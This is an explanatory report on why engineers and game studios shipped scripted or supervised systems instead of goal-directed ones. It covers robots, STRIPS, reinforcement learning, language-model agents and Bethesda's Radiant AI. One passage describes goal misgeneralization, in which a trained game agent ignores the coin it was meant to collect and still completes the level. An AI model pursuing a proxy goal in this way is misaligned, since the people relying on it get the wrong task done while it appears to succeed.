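# When builders chose less autonomous systems over goal-directed agents

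## Goal-directed and scripted systems, and what counts as a retreat

A goal-directed system is given an outcome to reach and chooses its own steps towards it, as a chess program does when it picks moves to win a game. A scripted system follows steps that a person wrote in advance, along with the conditions for taking them. A washing machine is scripted because it runs a cycle that its manufacturer fixed, and most working robots are scripted too. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) assessed robots that perceive, decide and act without human control. This definition excluded the large majority of industrial robots, which follow scripts or are steered remotely by a person.

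Engineers in several fields built or tried goal-directed systems and then shipped something more scripted, more limited or more closely supervised. Companies now sell AI agents, which are large language models (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) that use software tools to carry out tasks. The pressures that led earlier builders to give up autonomy may limit these agents too, or the agents may become so reliable and valuable that those pressures stop mattering.

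### Moving a box across a room

Suppose a robot has to carry a box across a room, and somebody moves the box half a metre after the engineers have left. What the robot does next depends on how they built it.

The simplest design is a fixed script. OSHA's *Industrial Robots and Robot System Safety*, a chapter of a manual from the US workplace safety agency, describes how factories set up most of their robots. An operator leads the arm through the job with a handheld control, and the controller stores the positions and replays them. Many of these arms have sensors, but the sensors track the arm's own position and speed, not the object it is meant to pick up. If that object has been moved, the arm still goes to the old spot, closes its gripper and completes the rest of the motion empty. The manual warns that the robot's movements are predictable only while the workpiece and the surroundings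 stay constant.

Engineers can add conditions to a script, so that a robot stops and sounds an alarm if a sensor finds no box at the pick-up point, or uses the left-hand movement if the box is at the left-hand mark. Video game studios have built characters this way for decades, using finite state machines (a list of states, with the events that switch the character from one to another) and behaviour trees (tasks arranged in branches, with simple actions at the tips). *Social Impact*, a section of an online AI textbook, says the drawback of behaviour trees is that the designer must specify every possible behaviour beforehand. A robot with such a script can handle the moved box if its programmer anticipated the new position. Otherwise it performs the default action, which ideally is to stop.

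A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to a goal. People describe the individual actions, and the program works out their order. Around 1970, the Stanford Research Institute had a wheeled robot with a push bar and a television camera, and a planner called STRIPS. A simplified form of STRIPS later controlled the enemies in the 2005 game *F.E.A.R.* *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) explains how the robot would carry out its plans. In STRIPS, each action has preconditions, a list of facts it removes from the robot's model of the world, and a list of facts it adds. For example, pushing one box up to another requires that the robot be next to a pushable box and that both boxes be in the same room.

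A second program monitors the plan. For a plan of *n* steps, it computes sets of facts K₁ to Kₙ₊₁, where Kᵢ contains everything that must be true for steps *i* to *n* to succeed, and Kₙ₊₁ is the goal. Before every action, it checks these sets from last to first. If Kₙ₊₁ holds, the job is finished. If the first set found to hold is an earlier Kᵢ, the robot performs action *i*. If none holds, STRIPS makes a new plan.

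Fikes illustrated this with a robot that must bring three boxes together using a map with three errors. The robot bumps into a box missing from the map, backs off, takes a picture and adds the box to the map. It then drives to the first box's mapped position, touches nothing, takes another picture and corrects the map. The corrected map shows that the first box is already beside its neighbour, so the robot doesn't push it. Then the robot finds that a door shown as open on the map is closed, and STRIPS plans a route through two other doors.

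Fikes anticipated that scenario rather than recording it from a run. The method depends on actions having the effects their descriptions list. It fails if the camera misses the box, or if the model lists a box as pushable when it is too heavy to push. Checking facts with a theorem prover was also slow enough that Fikes devoted part of the paper to reducing the number of checks.

A learned policy is a rule for choosing actions that comes out of training on data or out of trial and error. Nobody writes it by hand. Reinforcement learning is the trial-and-error method, in which actions that lead to more reward become more likely. Mahadevan and Connell used it at IBM in 1991 to train a real robot, OBELIX, to push cardboard boxes across a laboratory. OBELIX reduced its sensor readings to 18 yes-or-no values and had five movements to choose from. While pushing, it received +1 for each step in which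 it moved forward in contact with something and −3 when it lost the box. After each action *a* in situation *x*, which led to reward *r* and a new situation *y*, the program updated a score:

$$Q(x,a) \leftarrow Q(x,a) + \beta\,\bigl(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(y,a') - Q(x,a)\bigr)$$

Here β sets how fast scores change, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The robot took the highest-scoring action 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. The learned behaviours performed close to or better than a hand-written program, though the hand-written program remained better at finding boxes.

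OBELIX stored no location for the box, so moving the box half a metre only changed its sensor readings. It struggled because sonar detects boxes poorly. Many newer learned policies have far better sensing but perform much worse when the box moves.

These newer policies are vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Researchers often train and test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) changed those tasks slightly, for instance by moving the objects, and two leading models' success rates fell to zero on one group of tasks. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six models after swapping the positions of the requested object and another one. Five closed the gripper almost exclusively at the object's old position. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in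 42 of 200 attempts. Inside π0.5, attention to the object's name shifted to the new location, but the arm usually went to the old one. The instruction had been directing the arm to the object's position in training. When the researchers blocked the direct route from instruction to movement and left only the route through the image, correct reaches rose from 29 to 64 in 200 by a stricter count.

π0.5 also failed more often the farther the object was from its usual place. In *RageVLA*, Singh and Kanjilal (2026) found that it succeeded every time when the object had not been moved, about 60% of the time at 14 cm away, 10.5% at 28 cm along one axis of the table, and never at 35 cm. The standard training data explain much of this, because they show each task 50 times in almost the same layout. Singh and Kanjilal trained their own policy on demonstrations with the objects scattered at random, and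 it succeeded in 86.5% of attempts at 28 cm along that axis and in about half along the other. They also gave it an explicit list of object positions, so the result does not isolate the effect of the data.

Game-playing programs show the same fault. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a program trained on levels where a coin always lay at the far right. When the coin was placed elsewhere, the program generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. More varied training made this less common. This kind of failure is awkward for builders because a learned policy may smoothly complete the wrong task, whereas a script with a sensible default stops and sounds an alarm.

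The four designs can also be combined. In *ASPIRE* (2026), a language model writes a robot program for each task, tries it on practice layouts, repairs it and then runs the finished program on new layouts. The goal-directed part finishes its work beforehand, and a program with fixed steps and conditions moves the arm. ASPIRE beat the strongest rival on all three groups of LIBERO-PRO tasks that its developers tried. Singh and Kanjilal report that, in a simpler version of the system, the two most successful language models took roughly an hour and cost $12 to $18 per task.

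### Five questions about autonomy

Autonomy is how much a system decides without a person. It helps to ask about it in five parts:

1. Who sets the goal?
2. Who chooses the steps?
3. Does the system's behaviour change through learning?
4. May it act without approval?
5. How wide is its range of actions?

The table lists answers for the robots above and for AlphaGo, the Go-playing program whose abilities Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) describe in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*.

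| System | Goal | Steps | Learning | Acts without approval | Range of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taught factory arm | Person | Person | None | Yes | Stored movements |
| Robot with STRIPS | Person | Planner | None, though it corrects its map | Yes | Driving, pushing and taking pictures in a few rooms |
| OBELIX | Person, through rewards | Learned policy, under conditions people set | By trial and error | Yes | Five movements |
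| AlphaGo | Person | Program | From expert games and self-play | Yes | Legal moves in Go |

The factory arm acts thousands of times without anyone's approval but makes no decisions, while AlphaGo chooses its moves very well but can affect only a board game. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use somewhat different dimensions and also find that a system can score higher on one than on another. On their 0-to-5 scales, a Waymo driverless car scores 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality, while ChatGPT-3.5 scores 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality.

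A system's permission to act can change while everything else about it stays the same. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a financial program that recommends trades with one that executes them, and a medical program that suggests a diagnosis with one that gives the treatment. The two programs in each pair might do the same calculation. The difference is an approval step, where the system must stop until a person accepts its proposal. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision that need not follow from the system's capabilities.

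A narrower range of actions can make a system more useful. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team connected language models to robots in several ways. The models mostly failed when they controlled the joints directly, but they completed real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller.

To describe a learning system accurately, we need to specify when it learns. If a company trains a policy and freezes it before selling it, the product behaves like any other fixed program, except that nobody wrote its rules. A product that keeps learning after it is sold is much harder to test in advance, because it is no longer quite the same system the company tested.

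### Workflows and language-model agents

The vocabulary for separating scripted from goal-directed language-model systems comes from Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 post by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang. People had been using "agent" in many senses, and Willison complained in a blog note of the same title that most of them assumed everyone else shared their definition. The post calls a system a workflow if code written in advance controls the order of the steps, and an agent if the language model controls it.

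Suppose a customer emails to ask for a refund. In a workflow, the code first has a language model classify the email as a refund request, a general question or a technical problem. The code then follows the refund branch, where another call to the model drafts a reply and a programmed check compares the amount with the order. The model can get a step wrong, but it cannot skip the check or add a new step. An agent gets the same email and a set of tools, such as a search of the order database and a function that issues refunds. It calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next, repeating this until it finishes or reaches a limit on the number of turns. Either design can include an approval step before the refund is issued.

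The line between workflows and agents is somewhat blurry. In one of the post's workflow patterns, a central model breaks a task into parts that nobody specified beforehand and hands them to other models, which makes the system partly agent-like.

Anthropic advised developers to start with the simplest thing that works, often a single call to a model. It recommended workflows for well-defined tasks and agents for open-ended ones where nobody can predict the number of steps. Agents cost more, and their errors can compound. If each step has an independent 95% chance of success and no errors are corrected, a run of twenty steps succeeds about 36% of the time. Agents do better when they can see the results of their actions and correct their mistakes, which is one reason Anthropic recommended them for programming, where automated tests provide those results.

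### The test for a retreat

In this report, a retreat is a case where builders built or seriously tried a more autonomous design, could have continued with it, and shipped a less autonomous one instead, for reasons that are on record.

Without the test, some events can be mistaken for retreats. A factory that replaces its robots with people has given up automation, but if the robots were replaying stored movements, it has not given up a goal-directed system. A company that repairs a faulty script improves the script without changing how autonomous the system is. A company that goes bankrupt halfway through a project has not chosen between two designs. None of these events shows that builders preferred something else when they could have had a goal-directed system, which is the preference that matters for AI agents.

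Starting with a tight limit on an agent's autonomy and keeping that limit is also different from retreating. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams and collected survey answers about 86 agents in use or in pilot trials between April and November 2025. Of these agents, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and the researchers concluded that organisations deliberately trade capability for control. This is good evidence of what builders wanted in 2025, but it doesn't show how many of them had first let their agents run longer without intervention.

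A case needs recorded reasons so that it doesn't rest on explanations outsiders supplied afterwards. Builders can also flatter themselves, so a reason given at the time of the decision is better evidence than one from an interview ten years later. It also matters which of the five questions the change concerned, because a company might let a product learn and, in the same release, take away its permission to act.

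OBELIX nearly qualifies as a retreat. Mahadevan and Connell first had the robot learn the whole job as one behaviour, with a single reward for pushing. In a run of 2,000 steps, that version spent 35 pushing a box. They then split the job into finding, pushing and getting unstuck, and decided themselves when each behaviour applied and which took priority. With the same learning method, the robot now pushed for 72 steps. They had built the more autonomous version, could have continued with it, and published results showing that it did worse. OBELIX falls short because it was a laboratory robot that nobody shipped, and its builders had no customer to answer to.

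## Game characters with goals of their own, from Oblivion to Starfield

Bethesda, a game studio with several million customers to satisfy, tried to give the inhabitants of a whole game world goals of their own in *The Elder Scrolls IV: Oblivion* (2006). The player explores a province of towns, forests and dungeons and takes on quests. Around a thousand non-player characters keep shops, guard gates and hand out the quests. Bethesda named the system that directs them Radiant AI. In 2004 and 2005, the studio promised that its designers would give a character a goal, such as eating at a certain hour, and the character would work out how to achieve it.

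Todd Howard, who led the project, described the ambition to fans in December 2004, in an exchange kept as *Oblivion Fan Interview* on UESP, a fan-run encyclopedia of the series. In the previous game, *Morrowind*, a villager called Fargoth sneaks about, steals a ring and hides it in a tree stump, which took heavy scripting. Howard wanted characters to do that sort of thing with no script at all, and said they now did. He conceded that players who hadn't been told what Fargoth was up to would never have noticed, or would have thought it looked odd. The team was now working on getting players to perceive the new behaviours.

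### How the characters worked

Bethesda released its editing program to the public, so players can inspect what directs any character. Each character has a list of packages, and each package names one kind of behaviour, such as eating, wandering or following somebody. A package also holds a schedule (month, day, hour and duration), a location with a radius, a target with a count, and any further conditions, according to UESP's *Mod File Format/PACK*. UESP's guide to the editor explains that the time and the conditions determine which package is active. In *Skyrim*, the next game in the series, the game goes down the list from the top and runs the first package whose conditions hold, according to UESP's *AI Packages Tab*. If none does, it tries a default list.

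A baker might have one package for sleeping from ten at night, one for standing behind the counter from eight in the morning and, below those, one for wandering round the square at any other time. This timetable leaves the baker very little to decide.

The Find package specifies less of the character's behavior. A designer can give it a location, a kind of target and a number. According to UESP's *Find Package*, the character walks to the location, searches within a set distance, lists the targets there up to the required number, and goes to "activate" each one. Depending on the target, this means picking up an object, opening a container, sitting in a chair or attacking a creature. If the target is another person, the character talks to them, or fights them if it dislikes them. If the targets run out too early, the character wanders nearby and checks again from time to time.

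Theft depends on a score called responsibility, which runs from 0 to 100. According to UESP's *AI Button*, a character with a score below 30 will commit crimes, such as stealing food when it has an Eat package, and a character with a score of 100 will report crimes even when no guard is present. Suppose a beggar has an Eat package for noon, no bread and a responsibility of 20. She looks for food, and if the nearest loaf belongs to somebody else, she takes it. A designer scheduled the meal and set the low score but did not script the theft, which depends on where the bread is.

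The real rule seems to be more complicated than the documented one, and fans took six years to work it out, even with access to the game's editor. In UESP's *Oblivion talk:Responsibility*, a player reported in 2009 that a character with a responsibility score of 50 had stolen from an inn. Another player ran tests in 2012 and concluded that characters also steal when their sneak skill exceeds their responsibility, unless their responsibility is 100.

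An *Oblivion* character eats by following a routine with a few branches. A person wrote the steps, and the game fills in the object, the route and sometimes the victim. Radiant AI is therefore not a planner like STRIPS. In terms of who chooses the steps, it falls between a script and a goal-directed system, but much closer to a script.

### The skooma dealer

GamesBeat's *Dimming the Radiant AI in Oblivion* reproduces the best-known story about Radiant AI, told by Emil Pagliarulo, a designer on the game. In one quest for the Dark Brotherhood, a guild of assassins, the player could meet a shady merchant who sold skooma, the drug of the Elder Scrolls world. During testing, players arrived to find him dead because characters from the local skooma den wanted the drug, had none, and were killing him to get his.

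The addicts may have killed the merchant without planning to rob him, although the story makes it sound as though they had thought of robbery and murder as a way to get the drug. A Find package aimed at a person can end in a fight if the character dislikes that person, and a separate aggression score makes characters attack anyone they like less than a set amount. If addicts with low responsibility scores were sent to look for skooma and disliked the merchant, that might have been enough to get him killed. Pagliarulo didn't describe the mechanism, so this is a guess.

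The killing can't happen in the game Bethesda sold. *What was Radiant AI, anyway?*, a long analysis by the blogger Paavo, checks this against the released game files. The addicts live in a locked cabin. The other characters who visit the den carry no skooma and have no AI package that would send them looking for it. Merchants' stock is also stored in hidden chests, not in their pockets, so killing a merchant wouldn't yield the goods.

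Pagliarulo may still be right, because he was describing a test version. A character drinks a potion in a demonstration video Bethesda showed in 2005, and a package for consuming skooma, modelled on the one for eating, would have been easy to make. The released game's files contain no such package, but they can't show whether Bethesda removed it or the story was exaggerated as it was retold.

Other stories are less well sourced. In one that has circulated for years, a hungry guard leaves his post to hunt, the other guards go off to arrest him, and the townspeople loot the unguarded shops. No named developer has vouched for it. The closest story from a named developer describes a much smaller incident. Bruce Nesmith, later the lead designer of *Skyrim*, recalls in FRVR's *Elder Scrolls designer explains that Radiant AI is an “enormous” investment* (2025) that he was talking to an *Oblivion*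 character when a guard ran past chasing a deer and shouting that somebody wouldn't get away with it. He saw this while playing and remembers it as a glitch he was fond of. The skooma dealer story deserves more weight than the hungry guard story because a designer who worked on the game told it and named the quest that broke.

### Why Bethesda held the characters back

Pagliarulo said the team had consciously toned down some behaviours because the characters were so "smart and determined" that they ruined quests. He found the results funny and often wonderful, but said designers needed some control over the scenes they were making. Designers write the steps of a quest in advance. If the third step is a talk with the merchant, the merchant has to be alive and in the right place whenever the player arrives, whether after one hour or eighty.

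Howard's remark about Fargoth gives another reason, which is that players can't see why characters act as they do. A player who walks into a shop and finds the shopkeeper dead can't see the hunger, the low score and the missing bread that led to it. The scene looks exactly as it would if the game had a fault, so the player takes the clever behaviour for a bug. This problem is specific to systems built to make an impression on people, unlike a trading program, which can make money even if nobody understands how.

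*Ultima Online*, an online game from 1997, had a similar history. In *Why don't our NPCs…*, the designer Raph Koster recalls that its shopkeepers once moved about, and that the team tried and failed to make them walk purposefully from one tool of their trade to the next. Players then complained that shopkeepers wandered off mid-conversation, so the team froze them in place. Koster fought the change for a long time and lost, because players mainly used these characters to get items. The team also had characters bow to famous players. In the first version, they bowed to every notable person every time, and the team removed the bowing altogether, although it could have adjusted it.

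Koster's wisps show how little work a studio needed to give the impression of an inner life. These glowing creatures spoke in random syllables, sometimes mixed with a word they had just overheard or one from a short list. Players held a conference about them and reported that wisps healed people, joined unfair fights and gave out quests, though the script did none of these things. It also saved the team from writing a great deal of dialogue. If players can overlook real motives in one game and imagine them in another, a studio has little commercial reason to build them.

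### How much Bethesda removed

*Oblivion* meets most of the criteria for a case in which builders chose a less autonomous system. Bethesda built and ran a version that gave characters more freedom, then shipped one that gave them less, and a designer explained why in his own words. It is unclear how large the reduction was.

A critic at GamesBeat concluded that Bethesda had lobotomised its characters, because after more than 200 hours of play the critic could recall only one piece of unusual behaviour, two archers fighting to the death in a forest. The critic guessed that the real motive was sales, since players hate it when things break. But the critic was comparing the released game with an earlier one they had never played and knew only through stories.

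The case for a small step starts from what Pagliarulo actually said, which is that the team toned things down "in some cases". To keep the skooma dealer alive, a designer could delete one package, raise a few responsibility scores, lock a door or mark the dealer as a character who can't die. Each of these is a change to the data of a single scenario, and the system underneath stays as it was. Characters in the released game do still steal food, as the players' tests found. And since the packages were never a planner, Bethesda had no planner to take out. *Oblivion*'s enemies and shopkeepers never had anything like goal-oriented action planning, the simplified form of STRIPS in *F.E.A.R.*

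The second reading fits the evidence better. Bethesda limited the actions open to particular characters but did not change who chose the steps. Much of the lost freedom had existed mainly in how the studio described the game beforehand.

Bethesda made a clearer removal in its next big game, *Fallout 3* (2008). The game used a descendant of the same editor, which still listed responsibility among its character settings, but GECK Wiki's *AI Data Tab* marks it "Not used". The score that had let hungry characters steal no longer did anything. Without a recorded reason, this change can't count as a retreat on its own, though it is consistent with the complaints from 2004 and 2005.

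### Skyrim and Starfield

Nesmith disputes that Bethesda gave up on the idea. He told FRVR that Radiant AI was more prevalent in *Skyrim* (2011) than in *Oblivion*, and that players noticed it less because it ran more smoothly. He said he would claim this "with or without evidence", but he gave specific examples. If the player drops an item, bystanders may fight over it, ask whether they can keep it, or sell it to a shopkeeper. If the player kills somebody, a relative may take over the dead person's role. An opponent who wanted a better weapon would sometimes run to the treasure chest the player was about to open and come back with one.

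In PC Gamer's *Skyrim's version of Radiant AI was developed from a drawing*, Nesmith recalls a napkin sketch by Bethesda's Howard, with a hero in the middle and lines running out to houses and monsters. In *Morrowind*, the player acted on the world. In *Oblivion*, the inhabitants also began to act on each other a little, and in *Skyrim*, Howard wanted the world to react to the player. Nesmith and the designer Kurt Kuhlmann first proposed that a murdered character's relative should seek revenge. Howard liked the idea and asked for others that didn't involve murder. They proposed about 30 player actions that the game could detect, such as stealing an item or arriving somewhere new, and nearly all of them went into the game.

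When one of these things happens, the game goes through a list of possible quests and starts one only if its conditions are met. It then fills the quest's roles with suitable characters, such as the victim's brother or whoever is standing closest to the dropped sword.

This is still a script with blanks in it, since people wrote the goals and the steps, but it reacts to far more than *Oblivion* did, and Nesmith is fair to call it deeper. It also addresses Howard's old worry about Fargoth, because the chain begins with something the player did, which gives the player a chance of understanding why a stranger has just attacked. In *Oblivion*, the cause might be something that happened in a cabin the player had never visited.

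Paavo's analysis puts numbers on the change by counting packages in the files of three games. The last column below multiplies the other two.

| Game | Packages | Share with a schedule | Scheduled packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Oblivion* (2006) | about 7,200 | about half | about 3,600 |
| *Skyrim* (2011) | about 6,000 | 25% | about 1,500 |
| *Starfield* (2023) | about 3,500 | 6% | about 210 |

Fewer packages need not mean less autonomy, because the same behaviour can take up one package or many. A few weeks after *Oblivion* came out, a player asked on UESP's *Talk:AI Package* page how to avoid making eight identical packages for eight locations. A user called Kkuhlmann, who wrote about the game's design as "we" and was presumably the Bethesda designer, suggested a single package aimed at an invisible marker, which a script could move around. This would replace eight packages with one without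 changing the character's behaviour. Later game editors also included a Sandbox package, which covers sitting, eating and strolling about, where *Oblivion* needed several packages. In *Skyrim*, characters can fall back on shared default lists, so one package may serve hundreds of them.

A schedule is also a poor measure of freedom, because a package that puts the baker behind the counter at eight is the most scripted part of the baker's behavior. The falling share does suggest that fewer characters in *Starfield*, a game spread over many planets, have a daily routine that a designer laid out by hand, and players have noticed. But it gives almost no evidence about whether characters choose how to reach their goals.

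Nesmith says other studios have not copied Radiant AI because of the cost. He called the investment "enormous", and Bethesda spread it over several games. A studio building a similar system would have to spend that money on behaviour that, by Nesmith's account, players stop noticing once it works.

### Characters run by language models

With language models, a studio can now have a character respond to things no designer foresaw, without writing the responses. Several games shipped with such characters in 2025 and 2026, and the studios mostly put them where misbehavior wouldn't break a quest.

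*inZOI*, a life simulation in which the player runs a household in a modern city, was released in early access in March 2025. By default, the city's people follow rules, but its South Korean publisher, KRAFTON, included an experimental setting called Smart Zoi. In PC Gamer's *Inzoi is creating a newfangled life sim NPC*, the game's director, Kjun, described rule-based characters in general as entirely scripted and predictable. With Smart Zoi on, a small language model running on the player's computer governs what characters think and do. The chipmaker NVIDIA, which supplied the model, gives the example of a considerate character who might decide to offer food to a hungry stranger. At the end of each day, the characters adjust their schedules based on what happened to them, which no *Oblivion* character could do.

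The player can read a Smart Zoi's thoughts as they occur, and can type in text to change its actions or its goals in life. This makes the character's motives visible, though they may not be sensible. KrASIA reported moods that swung without warning, including a character who flew into a rage after stepping in a puddle. The setting also slowed the game badly, reportedly cutting the frame rate on one expensive graphics card from 120 frames a second to 45, though players could limit it to characters on the screen. Because a life simulation has no plot to break, KRAFTON could tolerate some odd behaviour as long as players had turned the setting on themselves.

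*Where Winds Meet*, a Chinese martial-arts game, uses chatbots for some of its minor characters. It came out in China in January 2025 and elsewhere that November, and The World of Chinese puts its international audience at 15 million. Players can type or speak freely to these characters, and a model composes the replies. An insulted character may attack, and a persuaded one may complete a quest for the player. But GamingBolt's *What’s the Deal With Where Winds Meet’s NPC Chatbots?* explains that these characters don't replace the major ones, and that nothing they say alters the story or the lore. A players' guide from All Things How says each conversation has a hidden winning condition, which determines whether the character's friendship rank goes up. The rank in turn brings titles and weekly gifts. So the designers have fixed in advance what players can gain from these conversations.

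Players immediately tested the characters' limits. One player quoted in PC Gamer's *Wuxia MMO Where Winds Meet is full of AI chatbot NPCs* boasted of convincing a character that he had fathered a child with the player's own character. This is funny in a side character, but in one who had to deliver the next chapter of the story, it could block the player's progress, as with Oblivion's skooma dealer. Studios also have a legal reason for caution. The law firm Fenwick warns them that they are responsible for whatever appears in their game, whether or not a model produced it, and recommends filters, topic limits and logs.

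KRAFTON's PUBG Ally has the most fully documented division of labour. *PUBG: Battlegrounds* is a shooting game in which players search an island for equipment and fight until one side is left. For two weeks in June 2026, players could team up with an AI partner that listened, talked and fought. Two of its builders, Hyunseung Kim and Yujeong Son, explained the design in an interview with NVIDIA (2026). A language model with two billion parameters interprets what the player wants, decides what to find out about the match, speaks, and chooses actions. A behaviour tree carries out those actions. It also handles movement, aiming and immediate combat reactions by itself, because the language model reasons too slowly for them. Deciding which tasks each layer should handle took a significant share of the engineering effort.

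The builders limited what Ally could do and know before the model made any choice. Ally plays on one map and in one mode. It has a list of items it can use and items it can only recognise, and all others are treated as nonexistent. To learn the state of the match, such as its health or how many bullets it has left, Ally has to call tools that return plain text from the game engine. Its instructions forbid it to treat anything else as fact. Kim and Son presented the closed world as a way to make the rest of the work tractable. They had tried larger models on remote servers, but dropped them because the replies came too slowly.

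Ally keeps a profile of the player between matches, with favourite weapons and landing spots. One tester asked it to look out for a Beryl, a type of rifle, and from the following match it looked for one unprompted. The model itself doesn't change between matches, so apart from the profile, players get the same system KRAFTON tested.

KRAFTON started with these limits rather than retreating to them. TechRadar (2026) was unimpressed by the beta. When NVIDIA's interviewer asked whether more autonomy came next, Kim and Son said they first wanted to learn how people liked to play with such a partner.

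## Game enemies that plan, and designers' need for control

The enemies in *F.E.A.R.*, a shooting game that Monolith Productions released a few months before *Oblivion*, planned their own actions, whereas *Oblivion*'s characters followed routines written by people. Monolith had only one programmer for the characters' behaviour. Jeff Orkin, who described the game's planner in *Three States and a Plan* (2006), says the studio hoped to hand some of that work to the characters.

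In the studio's earlier spy game, *No One Lives Forever 2*, each goal came with a fixed routine. Some out-of-shape policemen had to stop for breath during a chase, so the chasing routine that all characters shared needed an extra branch just for them. Late in development, the team decided that characters should switch on the light when they entered a dark room, and had to revisit the routine inside every goal. With a planner, the team could have added one action for switching on the light and made a lit room a precondition of walking in.

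Orkin's method, goal-oriented action planning, gives each character prioritized goals and a set of actions. As in STRIPS, each action has preconditions and effects. Orkin added a cost for each action and replaced STRIPS's lists of facts with a short, fixed list of variables, such as whether the character's weapon is loaded. An action can also run ordinary code to check something that would take too much computation to track constantly, such as whether there is a safe escape route.

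Orkin illustrates this with a soldier, an assassin and a rat that have the same two goals, patrolling and killing the enemy. The soldier patrols on foot and shoots. The assassin clings to a wall until it spots the player, then jumps down and attacks with its fists. The rat has no way to attack, so it keeps patrolling.

### How a soldier picks an attack

Suppose a soldier sees the player across a room. His gun is empty and in its holster. He has the five actions below, with costs made up for this example.

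| Action | Precondition | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw gun | None | Gun in hand | 1 |
| Load gun | Gun in hand | Gun loaded | 2 |
| Shoot | Gun loaded | Player dead | 2 |
| Run to player | None | Next to player | 4 |
| Punch | Next to player | Player dead | 3 |

He can draw, load and shoot for a total of 5, or run and punch for a total of 7. The planner finds the cheaper plan with A\*, a search algorithm that games also use to find routes across a map. In an earlier article, *Applying Goal-Oriented Action Planning to Games*, Orkin recommends searching backwards from the goal. A\* gives each partial plan a score:

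$$f = g + h$$

Here *g* is the cost of the actions in the plan so far, and *h* is an estimate of the remaining cost. Orkin suggests using the number of conditions the plan has not yet met as *h*.

The soldier can kill the player by shooting or punching. A plan that ends with shooting has *g* = 2 and one unmet condition, a loaded gun, so *f* = 3. A plan that ends with punching has *g* = 3 and one unmet condition, so *f* = 4. The planner always extends the plan with the lowest score, so it puts loading before shooting, which raises that plan's score to 5. Punching now has the lowest score, and adding the run across the room completes that plan with a score of 7. The unfinished shooting plan scores only 5, so the planner returns to it and adds drawing the gun. That completes the plan with a score of 5, and the soldier draws, loads and shoots.

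Suppose a designer raises the cost of loading from 2 to 5. The shooting plan reaches a cost of 8 as soon as it includes loading. The punching plan is complete at a cost of 7, so the search stops there, and the soldier runs across the room and punches the player, even though the designer never wrote an instruction to charge. The new cost also affects every other plan in which the soldier might load a gun, including plans the designer hasn't thought about.

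The soldier can also replan when a plan fails. Orkin describes a player who holds a door shut with his body. The soldier tries to open the door, fails, and decides to kick it. When that fails too, the soldier dives through the window.

Most plans in the game were much duller than this. In *Game AI Planning Analytics*, Jacopin (2014) logged 6,679 plans during almost four hours of play. Of these, 2,355 were the same two-step plan: go to a spot and use whatever was there. Jacopin also found no clear relationship between an action's cost and how often characters used it. The costs may still have had an effect, since a low-cost action can be rare if the situation for it seldom comes up. But Jacopin asked whether a game should store its most common plans and look them up, which would make that part of the system a script.

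### Behaviour trees and task networks

*Halo 2* (2004), a shooting game by the studio Bungie, used a behaviour tree, which let people state an enemy's priorities directly. Isla (2005), in *GDC 2005 Proceeding*, explains that at most branching points, the program goes down an ordered list and runs the first behaviour whose conditions hold. It keeps checking the list, so a behaviour near the top can interrupt one lower down.

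Bungie could have scored every behaviour and run the one with the highest score. Isla argued that people can adjust such scores to get the priorities they want with two or three behaviours, but that this is almost impossible with twenty. He preferred to write exceptions into the list. For example, a character should fight rather than get into a nearby vehicle, unless the player is in the vehicle. Bungie put an entry for that exception above fighting and left the ordinary entry for getting into vehicles below fighting.

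Level designers could also give a group of enemies an order that set the area they could occupy and their style of fighting. A defensive style ruled out charging and searching, while an aggressive one ruled out self-preservation. A badly made style could leave an enemy with nothing it was allowed to do, so designers chose from a small library that the lead designer and the AI programmer had approved.

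A hierarchical task network leaves more to the program. People write the possible ways of breaking a large task into smaller ones, and the planner chooses among these decompositions until only single actions are left. *SHPE*, by Menif, Jacopin and Cazenave, gives the example of attacking the player. If the character has a gun and can see the player, it shoots. If it has a gun but no clear view, it moves to where it can see the player and then shoots. In another decomposition, it stabs a player who is within reach.

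For the soldier in the example above, a designer could write one decomposition for drawing, loading and shooting and another for running and punching, and put the preferred one first. The soldier could still choose between them according to the situation, but he couldn't create a third decomposition.

Choosing a task network over a goal-oriented planner can mean losing solutions that nobody thought of. In an example from Orkin's article, an unarmed character wants to use a mounted laser, but its generator is off. A goal-oriented planner can work out that the character should switch on the generator first, even if nobody planned that sequence. A task network can do so only if its designers included the generator in a decomposition. In exchange, designers have a better idea of how characters will behave. An article on the industry website Game Developer, discussing *Horizon Zero Dawn*, whose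 robot animals use task networks, says the method suits games because designers can put together sequences of good behaviour that they expect to see.

### Why studios changed planners

High Moon Studios probably moved from goal-oriented planning to task networks while making its *Transformers* games. The studio's Cybertron games adopted goal-oriented planning, according to the video series AI and Games, and *Transformers: Fall of Cybertron* (2012) used a task network. Troy Humphreys of High Moon later wrote a textbook chapter on task networks, in which he presents them as one of several ways to select behaviour.

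Matt Tieger, the studio's game director, said in Game Informer's *The Enemies & AI Of Transformers* (2011) that players could transform and fly away before the enemies had decided what to do. The studio also gave enemies obvious animations and sounds so that players could tell what they were about to do. Tieger was explaining the redesign of the enemies as a whole, so the motive for changing the planner remains uncertain, though slow decisions and unreadable enemies would both be good reasons.

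Menif and colleagues say that several games switched from goal-oriented planning to task networks, which take more work to write but run faster. Speed is a separate reason from control, though a studio could want both. *Capturing the Essence* (Schwab and Hlavacs, 2021) says developers are reluctant to use planners because of the computation they need and because designers lack immediate control. It proposes running a goal-oriented planner in simulation, then evolving a behaviour tree that reproduces what the planner did. Designers can read and edit the resulting tree, and it runs as fast as one written by hand. *ASPIRE* divides the work the same way.

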